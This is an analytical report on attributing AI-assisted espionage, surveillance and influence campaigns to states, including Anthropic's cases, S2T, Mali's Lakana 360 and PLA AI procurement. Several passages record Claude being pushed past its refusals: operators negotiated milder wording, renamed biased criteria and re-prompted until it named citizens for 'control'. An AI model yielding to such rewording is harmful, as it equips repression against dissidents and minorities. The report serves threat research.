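GTG-10007 is much harder to classify. Anthropic describes several Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, Hunan. Two were undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic does not allege that either company knew of the operation, and a past internship and a job interview are no evidence that they did.

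The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and it got into a retailer's live systems. It ran Claude around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen AI agents also ran on a schedule to collect public material, including some from US military websites.

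Anthropic calls this a "sustained espionage operation" and says the material collected fits Chinese state priorities, but it does not call the group state-sponsored. It also says the operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which is difficult to reconcile with the records from Southeast Asia. The domestic victims make a foreign intelligence service somewhat less likely, though the interest in foreign governments is evidence against ordinary crime. The operators may have been working for someone, breaking in speculatively to have something to sell, as i-Soon did, or practising for a career. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the search for flaws to "two Chinese undergraduates", which goes further than Anthropic does, since they were two of several operators.

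### Skill as evidence of a state

For decades investigators treated a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic says sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It points out that a loose set of extortionists, a French-speaking political activist and GTG-20006 all attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

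These cases show that a small group using AI can now do work that once suggested a state, so skill has become weaker evidence of government involvement. They don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and, as Martin notes, gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Crude work was already poor evidence against state involvement, as i-Soon's phishing showed.

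Anthropic proposes that intent is the main remaining difference between state and non-state hackers. Investigators have to infer intent from whom the hackers target and how they use the stolen data. This works fairly well for GTG-20006, because few criminals would spend days studying a drone's vision system. It works badly for hired hackers, who may steal a foreign ministry's email purely for money. The customer's intent is then what matters, and the hackers may not have a customer until after the theft.

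The change makes a state's denial easier to believe. A government that blames students or patriotic volunteers for a large campaign no longer has to explain how they managed it. The change could also lead investigators to blame a state for the work of a capable individual. It affects legal responsibility much less, because the quality of the hacking does not prove state control.

Using a commercial model also leaves evidence in the developer's logs, as it did with GTG-1002. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, said the public knows of such cases only because a company investigated them, and warned that companies will stop publishing their findings if nobody rewards or requires it. Just Security argues that Anthropic could discover and stop GTG-1002 only because the group used a proprietary model. The operators Hunt.io found had already moved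 at least the reasoning to DeepSeek, and researchers learned of them because somebody had left a server open.

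## Private surveillance and influence firms

Some private firms sell governments surveillance or covert influence instead of break-ins. They used to need programmers, analysts who read the right languages, and writers for fake accounts. AI can now do much of that work, so a firm can be very small. In 2026, one consultant with a Claude subscription built a phone surveillance system for a national intelligence service.

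Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The surveillance operators it describes used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments watch.

### S2T and its unknown customer

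In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic concluded that S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or someone acting for it, ran the account. S2T appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools.

The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude returned each author's likely location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), and rated its confidence in each finding. The platform's briefings were in formal Arabic and looked like government documents, with suggested counter-messages and sentiment scores for each Gulf nationality. Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people, some supporting the Iranian government and some opposing it. The operator had made up more than 255 fake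 accounts, but Anthropic does not think anyone had used them. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case.

The briefings are the main sign of a government customer, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic says the platform was probably meant for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf but does not name a government. The project was still a pilot, so the briefings could have been samples for a sales pitch.

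S2T's earlier sales efforts are better documented. *When your "friends" spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) described a 93-page S2T brochure found among more than 500,000 leaked documents from the Colombian military. The company offered fake accounts to get into closed online groups, a phishing tool that installs spyware, and advertising databases to track people. Its cover letter to Colombian military intelligence listed "anti-government activists" alongside terrorists and cyber criminals. S2T did not respond to the journalists.

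Rueckert identified one probable state customer, Bangladesh's military intelligence agency, which appears to have received a shipment from an S2T subsidiary around the end of 2021. In Colombia, the offer went through a reseller and an intermediary, and the reseller said the army had not awarded it a contract. If S2T sells the same way in the Gulf, there could be two companies between an agency there and the person typing prompts into Claude.

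Anthropic says its findings independently corroborate the 2023 investigation. The product it saw resembles the one in the brochure, but Anthropic does not explain how it connected the account to S2T. If its investigators relied on that resemblance, the two sources are not independent.

### Contractors for Chinese state security

The group Anthropic calls GTG-14010 used Claude to look for informants in Syria. It wanted information about Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army and whom the Chinese government considers terrorists. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The operators used other tools to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. They used Claude to turn the messages into Chinese-language records and profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from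 their families or disillusioned.

The operators did not speak Arabic. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and role-played an Arabic-speaking expert to check the approach for mistakes. The operators offered payment for reports on the Uyghur units, though Anthropic does not say whether anyone accepted. They also planned a campaign to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad. Claude refused requests involving covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas, but it helped at every stage of the recruitment attempt.

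The evidence for a link to the Chinese state is fairly good. The group's interests match those of China's security services, and it noted which targets still had relatives in Xinjiang. That information gives a recruiter leverage only if the authorities in Xinjiang cooperate.

Anthropic has "low confidence" that the operators were a contractor and not a state security body acting directly. That rating does not apply to whether the work served the Chinese state. The main published evidence for a contractor is that the same operators drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government bureaus, which a bureau would have little reason to do. If a contractor did run the recruitment, an injured state would also have to prove that officials had directed it.

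GTG-14022 did more routine work, using Claude to write briefings for Chinese officials about dissidents, ethnic minorities, Taiwanese politicians and foreign media. An automated process took in 15 to 30 or more news articles a day. Claude scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them in official language, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting human rights violations in scare quotes. The operator told Claude to act as a senior public opinion analyst working for the Chinese government. Anthropic does not mention any refusals by Claude.

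Anthropic has medium confidence that GTG-14022 was a contractor with government clients, probably in state security or in the party bodies that manage propaganda and influence. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could take, which is good evidence that they were written for government officials. They are weak evidence that the writer was a contractor, since a civil servant could have produced the same briefings with the same daily routine and operating manual. Anthropic may have stronger evidence in its account records, but it has not published any.

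OpenAI has found similar vendors among its own users. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts, probably run from China, that wrote sales pitches and fixed code for a tool to monitor protests in Western countries. The sales material claimed that the tool sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, including Meta's open-weight Llama. In October 2025 OpenAI described users who asked ChatGPT to help draft proposals for social media monitoring, one of them supposedly for a government client. Two developers have therefore each found people using their chatbots to prepare surveillance products for sale to the Chinese state. These documents show a market for such products, but they don't prove that any agency bought one.

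### Security bureaus with their own accounts

Chinese officials also used Claude without a contractor. Anthropic groups three accounts as GTG-14021 and links them to local police and state security. All three were used for "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to collect online posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and campaign groups abroad. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It documented the process in a manual, including the prompt it used to have Claude act as an analyst for China's national security apparatus.

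Anthropic calls the third user a police academy student in one place and a police academic in another. Claude refused this user's request for a weekly stability maintenance report but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning, close monitoring or stopping them from filing petitions. In another of the three cases, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked consistently.

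Local bureaus therefore did not need a firm to reach an American model. Like the contractor, they produced briefings on a daily schedule, used official templates and had Claude play a government analyst. A contractor may be useful to such a bureau more for extra staff than for deniability. But using a contractor makes a large difference to a state that wants to deny involvement, because police units and security bureaus are state organs. The police academy user is harder to classify, because not everything a person does while studying or teaching at an academy is official.

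OpenAI reported a comparable case in February 2026. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

### Why the ban did not stop Mali's platform

GTG-50027 was a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali. According to Anthropic, the consultant worked with the state intelligence service, the ANSE, and used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform covers all three of Mali's mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards.

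Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. An AI component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the user had the warrant check for the dossiers switched off by default. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists.

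This is the clearest case of a state customer among the private surveillance projects, because Anthropic names the agency and hardly any private client could connect a system to every mobile network and the national register. The 25 million figure is the number of SIM cards the platform can reach, not the number of people the ANSE investigates.

Banning the consultant's account did little to the finished system, Lakana 360, because it did not run on Claude. Claude had designed the platform and written its code, but the ANSE ran the code on its own premises and used a locally installed model to write the dossiers. Anthropic does not name that model, but because it runs locally, no developer could see the dossiers or cut off the service. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) describes Lakana 360 as a system that Anthropic could not disable.

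The ban could still make the platform harder to repair or extend, at least until the consultant found another coding model. A ban would have done more against GTG-14022, where Claude itself read the articles every day, because the contractor would have had to connect a different model before producing another briefing. Even then, the ban might only have caused a delay. Klein told Axios that some operators had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans became too much trouble.

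AI developers therefore have their best chance to stop a system like Lakana 360 while someone is building it. But many of the requests needed to build one look like ordinary software work, such as storing call records or speeding up a search. Anthropic reports no refusals in the Malian case. It found the same weakness when two Iranian security units built surveillance tools. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to write the software.

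### Fake newsrooms from a French advertising agency

Firms that sell covert influence also give their clients plausible deniability, according to Anthropic, which calls the business "influence as a service." Anthropic measures how far a campaign spread with the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale does not measure whether the content changed anyone's mind.

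Anthropic traced one network, GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network had about 70 fake news websites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting, adding a political slant where the original had none. The network sometimes gave the same story opposite ideological slants for different audiences. Anthropic does not report that Claude refused any requests.

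The network's coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo is the only real clue to a customer. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the country's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The network's 318 articles about Congo mostly supported the Congolese government's position, and its page on the country was its most shared. Anthropic thinks one or more customers with an interest in the conflict may have paid for the coverage, but it could not confirm who they were. It found no evidence that any government directed the work.

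The Congolese articles made up less than 4% of the total, and the rest had no consistent politics. An advertising agency could have commercial reasons for running such a network, since the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and high-ranking sites are useful to many kinds of client. The Congolese government, a mining company or a private supporter could each plausibly have bought the articles on Congo. The agency's name does not identify the buyer, just as an Indian hacking firm's name does not identify its client.

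### A Turkish company and Malaysian voters

Anthropic found "clear links" between another platform, GTG-84005, and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Anthropic says BBS sold access to the platform, which its operators presented as a defence against disinformation but also advertised as a "military-grade" ecosystem for political operations. The platform mainly targeted Malaysia.

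The operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data and millions of voter records. The system also picked out disputes over race, religion and royalty. The operators used Claude to manage about 1,000 fake X accounts and to rewrite real reporting for a fake news site called *Malaysia Pulse*. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media with the attribution removed. Other documents made false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude identified one of these as material for political defamation and balked. It refused or partly refused at several other points, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued.

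Some of the work favoured Malaysia's government. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, and the operators' dashboard tracked views for a senior official. The operators also pursued a contract with the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the national regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that they won it. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation* (2026) reported the bid as unsuccessful, a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic's.

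None of this shows that the Malaysian government commissioned anything. A company hoping for a government contract might promote the prime minister to show what it could do, much like i-Soon's habit of hacking targets first and looking for a buyer afterwards. A political party or a private supporter could also have paid.

BBS denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" in a statement on 11 September, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The company said it was reviewing internally whether people previously associated with it had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and that it would file a criminal complaint against those responsible. The denial is hard to test from outside because a former associate might have had access to the kinds of web domains, server addresses and code repositories that Anthropic published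 as connected with the platform. Turkey's trade registry shows that two people each own half of BBS, but it does not show who used the account or who paid for the work.

The MCMC also denied involvement. *Laporan Anthropic* (Haizan, 2026) quoted its statement that the activities Anthropic described were not part of its functions or mandate. By mid-November Malaysia had asked Anthropic for an explanation (Vila Camino, 2026, *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA*).

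The Malaysian investigation then stalled. Deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching told parliament on 23 November that the regulator had no new information because Anthropic had not responded (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). A member of parliament complained that Teo had given the same answer on 11 November. Anthropic may hold payment and login records that would help identify the operators, who had hoped to sell to the regulator now investigating them.

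### Russian messages on Central African radio

The evidence of state involvement is much stronger in the Central African Republic. Anthropic banned the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. All Eyes On Wagner, a research project, reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. Wagner was a Russian mercenary company that fought and ran influence campaigns in several African countries.

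Anthropic linked the user to Politology, a Wagner influence unit that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. Anthropic calls the activity a covert operation directed by the Russian state. The user coordinated with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS and with the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui. A tip from All Eyes On Wagner brought the account to light, and the group also confirmed the identities of the people involved. The two investigations support each other but did not start independently.

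The user supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that supported Russia and the Central African government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user had it score staff articles and recommend whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring rewarded political views, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The user also forged defence ministry and gendarmerie documents.

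Claude refused to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led the security forces to act against them. The user then switched to claims from anonymous sources. In this case and the Malaysian one, a refusal stopped a particular text, but the operation continued.

Radio Lengo Songo has the features of a nominally private channel. Its contracts and scripts presented the material as the work of Central African journalists, although a Russian speaker directed it. But if Anthropic is right about Politology, an intelligence service took over a unit that had belonged to a private company, which would have made it easier for Russia to control the work and harder to deny responsibility.

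### What GoLaxy wanted to sell

GoLaxy is a seller in the Chinese market. A research institute under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University drew attention to a set of its internal documents in a New York Times essay, *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act*.

GoLaxy's system, which used a DeepSeek model, was supposed to follow online debates, build profiles of individuals and write messages tailored to each person for realistic fake accounts to post. The company's documents refer to work in Hong Kong when China imposed its national security law in 2020, and in Taiwan before the 2024 election. GoLaxy had also collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The Vanderbilt researchers did not find that the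 company had run a campaign in the United States.

GoLaxy denied building bot networks or psychological profiling tools, and said it had done no work on elections. The documents are evidence of what it planned and told customers, but a company has reasons to exaggerate in such papers, as HarfangLab warned about i-Soon's brochures. GoLaxy's ties to a state institute do not prove that an agency ordered any particular campaign.

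GoLaxy's use of DeepSeek left no logs with an American developer, and its own documents exposed it. They describe its products and ambitions in some detail but contain much less about what the fake accounts posted. Anthropic's logs, by contrast, show the texts but rarely the contract behind them.

### Reach and claims

The influence operations reached very different audiences, and the ones with the most impressive claims did not necessarily reach the most people.

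| Operation | What it used | What it claimed | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM | About 70 fake news sites and more than 320 X accounts | To be independent local newsrooms | Little engagement; Category Two |
| Platform linked to BBS | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | "Military-grade" political operations; millions of views | Category Two; Anthropic could not verify the views |
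| Radio Lengo Songo | FM broadcasts, Telegram and other local outlets | To be ordinary Central African journalism | Daily broadcasts; Category Four |
| GoLaxy | Profiles and AI-written posts for fake accounts | Work in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Only the company's own documents |

The Malaysian figures show why a firm's own numbers are a poor guide to its reach. The operators could set how many artificial views an account should receive, and the same dashboard then reported views as an outcome. A customer would see that the fake accounts were working, but not whether any Malaysian voter had read anything. The platform's YouTube channel had published one video.

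Radio Lengo Songo already had an audience and a route onto the national broadcaster, which it gained by trading airtime for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Anthropic found that state media had the widest genuine reach of any channel in its influence cases. Anthropic did not report how many people listened to Lengo Songo, and Category Four indicates only that the material spread through real media, not how many people it persuaded.

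A state that wants to influence foreigners seems to face a trade-off between deniability and reach. It can easily disown a hired firm that runs fake accounts, but the firm may reach almost nobody, while a state broadcaster has listeners but its owner is widely known. Putting Russian material on a local station offered some deniability and some reach, and it took Wagner years of investment.

The evidence for this trade-off is limited because Anthropic often finds campaigns while their operators are still preparing them. Anthropic says it stopped the LKM network before it could build an audience, so the network's low reach does not show that it would have failed. Successful firms may also be better at avoiding detection, or use models that nobody monitors.

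Governments can also run covert influence campaigns without hiring a firm. Anthropic linked one account, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user ran about 300 fake social media accounts, set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and wrote testimony for other people to give at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the UAE. Internal reports described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". The front organisation served the same purpose here as a private company does elsewhere. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Three and could not confirm that the testimony had reached its intended audience.

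OpenAI has found commercial influence work with similarly modest results. In June 2025 it described a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write many short TikTok and Facebook comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Most of the accounts posting them had few or no followers. Because such a company also sells ordinary marketing, it has a legitimate reason to have an AI account and to post in bulk.

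In a Kenyan case, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a user who kept returning to its platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing batches of 50 political tweets with Claude. The tweets praised the energy minister and attacked the opposition, and the same template also promoted retail brands. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and rated the campaign Category One, the lowest rating.

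## How China's military buys AI from private firms

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its AI purchases on its own procurement website. Investigators had to guess who was paying S2T and LKM, but here the customer is clear. It is harder to tell how independent the sellers are from the state, and whether their foreign suppliers and partners know about the military work.

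### A policy, a contract and a legal duty

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and research serve military modernisation, and the reverse. It grew out of Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy of encouraging military-linked state companies to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced it under that name in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* that Beijing wants the PLA to draw on the technology of the whole economy, and wants more competition in a defence industry that state companies have long dominated.

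The government relies mainly on changes to military purchasing that make it easier for civilian companies to bid. Registered military suppliers can also get subsidies, and some have offices in industrial parks dedicated to military-civil fusion. Provincial governments invest in promising firms, and civilian universities sign research agreements with state arms makers. Officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, but CSET thinks the goals are the same.

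Companies choose whether to bid for PLA contracts, though a company that wins one must deliver what it promised. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it, but it does not force a software company to sell to the army. Because the law applies to every Chinese company, being subject to it is not evidence that a particular company has helped the state.

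A contract often leaves a public notice, but help given under the intelligence law should leave no public trace, so outsiders could not tell whether a company without PLA contracts had assisted an intelligence service. People often confuse this legal duty with the policy of military-civil fusion. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, describes the policy as a mandate for private companies to collaborate with the armed forces. CSET instead describes incentives and lower barriers, and it found thousands of organisations competing for the work.

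### What 2,857 contract notices show

McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used language models to extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They included contracts for anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, from language models to drones and logistics systems.

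A total of 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. CSET credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent companies named on their websites, then looked closely only at the 338 organisations that had won two or more. It sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, meaning suppliers that report no state ownership and are outside the established defence industry.

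| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company, won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor won 20 or more.

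Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, concludes that private firms "are doing most of the delivering". That goes further than CSET's figures, in which state companies earned more than twice as much as nontraditional vendors. The three-quarters share leaves out organisations that won only one contract, which CSET did not classify and which make up the large majority of winners.

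The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, which is small next to the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The notices exclude classified purchases, so CSET's figures almost certainly understate how much AI the PLA buys and may miss the most sensitive work. Some notices from early 2023 are also missing.

CSET found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts on which their bids appear, and state companies won 63%. CSET takes this as evidence against the idea that state companies face little competition. The evidence is weak because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so a small firm that always came fourth would never appear.

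### How private the vendors are

CSET accepted companies' own accounts of their ownership, but it says that many of the nontraditional vendors "almost certainly" have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. The vendor with 20 contracts, iFlytek Digital, shows how hard ownership is to trace. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet and that the United States put on its Entity List in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. A foreign seller that checked only whether iFlytek still held shares would have missed this connection. CSET does not say why iFlytek sold.

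Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, has ties to the state. Its founder was a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. It sold a medium-sized combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete military system. CSET counts Tengden as a nontraditional vendor because it does not describe itself as state-owned.

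Most vendors are much smaller than this. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and all but six of the 214 suppliers with less than $10 million in registered capital are nontraditional vendors. They are nominally private in the sense that the PLA commissions some of their work. CSET offers no evidence that the PLA set them up as fronts, and many probably just want another customer.

### What the PLA asks for in public

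For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 requests for AI products and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

Some units openly asked for software to recognise people by their faces or walk, recover deleted data from phones and produce deepfakes. Units also wanted systems to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. The study found no requests for major weapons.

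Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published such sensitive requests partly to reach companies that had never worked for it. Most budgets were small, and many projects had to be finished in three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting and expected some projects to fail. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which kept out the newest firms.

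A request shows what a unit wanted, but the researchers could not determine whether anyone delivered a working system. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because the material is sensitive. Readers therefore have to trust CSET's quotations, much as they have to trust Anthropic's account of its logs.

### DeepSeek and 100 Trust

The PLA and its contractors can run DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own machines. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Washington think tank Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that named DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters did its own review of procurement notices and patents but could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025).

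*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a CSET paper by McFaul and Bresnick, describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

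A tender that names DeepSeek does not show that DeepSeek sold anything to the army, because the winning contractor can download the model and adapt it without the developer's help. The same applies to Alibaba's openly released models.

The PLA also has doubts about DeepSeek, despite the number of tenders. Researchers at one of its academies said the company's R1 model was too big for small vehicles in the field. They found the V3 model easier to deploy but said it sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive advice. Other Chinese analysts worried that someone could tamper with open-source components.

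Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a Taiyuan company with 266 employees, is the best-known private contractor in this market. Cheung and Lau say it won one of the biggest PLA contracts and is the only wholly private company in a national programme that promotes Chinese-made computing. It is cleared for classified projects, as i-Soon was.

Sun says 100 Trust won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau also list the company among the private firms that won DeepSeek work, but say that its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, were all for AI hardware. 100 Trust may mainly have supplied the machines that run the models. Its computers use Huawei chips, and it advertises their Chinese-made parts.

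In February 2026 the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust, its legal representative and the agent who handled its bid from all military procurement for a year because the company had submitted falsified bidding documents. Sun reads the case as a sign that demand has outrun the supply of capable firms, so bidders exaggerate. The case is also evidence about the relationship between the company and the army, because the company was evidently willing to deceive the army, and the army behaved like a customer by publicly punishing it.

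Sun argues that private firms do well in this market because they want to show loyalty, since they depend on Chinese chips that the state favours, and because they can adapt a free model faster than a state conglomerate can. The explanation is plausible, but Sun supports it mainly with 100 Trust, the company that falsified its bid. CSET's data cannot be used to test it because they end before DeepSeek tenders multiplied in 2025.

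### A civilian face abroad

The PLA cannot easily deny a purchase when it published the tender. Buying from a private firm gives it no legal distance either, because the PLA is a state organ and whatever it does with the software counts as China's own conduct. i-Soon was useful for denial because its own staff did the hacking, whereas most AI vendors only deliver a product.

The suppliers' civilian business matters more outside China. CSET found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in its data were not under US sanctions, and that many suppliers had research facilities or commercial operations abroad. JOUAV, a drone maker that won 12 of the contracts, says it has sold to clients in 40 countries. Its customers may only want a drone for surveying. Defense One (2025) suggested that a civilian crew could use such drones from a fishing boat to look for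 other ships, which would make the boat part of a surveillance network. China could then say it was only a fishing boat. Defense One reported no case of this happening.

The PLA also buys AI from universities whose military ties foreign partners may miss. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their research will reach the military. Of the 51 universities with two or more AI contracts from the PLA, 14 had a medium or low rating and eight were not on the institute's list. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts. Many of the civilian universities have American or European partners, who could check the rating and see little reason for concern. After a 2024 congressional report cited their Chinese partners' defence ties, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and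 the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua.

A supplier can also get the PLA American hardware. McFaul and Bresnick found a July 2024 request for supercomputer time that required the supplier to provide access to particular Nvidia chips, which would have let the army use controlled American chips on someone else's computers. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked to buy 16 Nvidia H100s, which were also under export controls. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses, but their documents show that some units wanted them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips.

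In these cases, anyone who reads the Chinese notice can see the military customer, but the foreign seller may know only the supplier. A company that looked up its Chinese customers in the PLA's procurement records would sometimes find the connection. Such checks are getting harder, because the requests CSET studied have gone offline and, according to Sun, China has restricted foreign access to company registers and court records. Sun also warns that the people behind a small sanctioned company can dissolve it and register the same team under a new name, but gives no example from the AI vendors.

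### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a US defence law requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The list covers companies that China's military or security forces control and companies that contribute to its defence industry. Tang (2026) reported in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* that the version published on 8 June 2026 had 188 entries. Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree were among the new names, and Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The Pentagon had posted a similar version in February and withdrawn it within minutes. That version left out two memory-chip makers, which Trump administration officials thought would wrongly suggest that the companies were no longer a threat.

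A company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies cannot win US defence contracts, and the Pentagon increasingly uses the list to restrict research funding. Being on the list does not by itself ban Americans from trading with the company, but it damages the company's reputation because investors take it as a warning. Stricter trade limits sometimes follow.

Another restriction, which took effect around the start of July, bars the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represent a listed one. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company, according to *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (The Straits Times, 2026). A federal judge gave Alibaba temporary relief that month and a preliminary injunction on 26 October, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen,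 2026). These orders concern the lobbying rule and do not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

Alibaba is suing the US defense department for putting it on the 1260H list of Chinese military companies. It says it is neither a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (Global Times, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu and BYD also rejected their listing. John McEntee, a lobbyist for Tencent, said that by the Pentagon's logic Ford and General Motors would be American military companies. China's embassy urged Washington to "correct its wrong practices", and China later imposed sanctions on 10 US military-related companies, two weeks after the June list came out.

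Alibaba's denial is consistent with CSET's findings. PLA units asked for Alibaba's models, but they could have obtained them without the company's involvement. The requests show that the PLA values Alibaba's technology, which is a good reason to be concerned about it, but they are weak evidence about the company's conduct.

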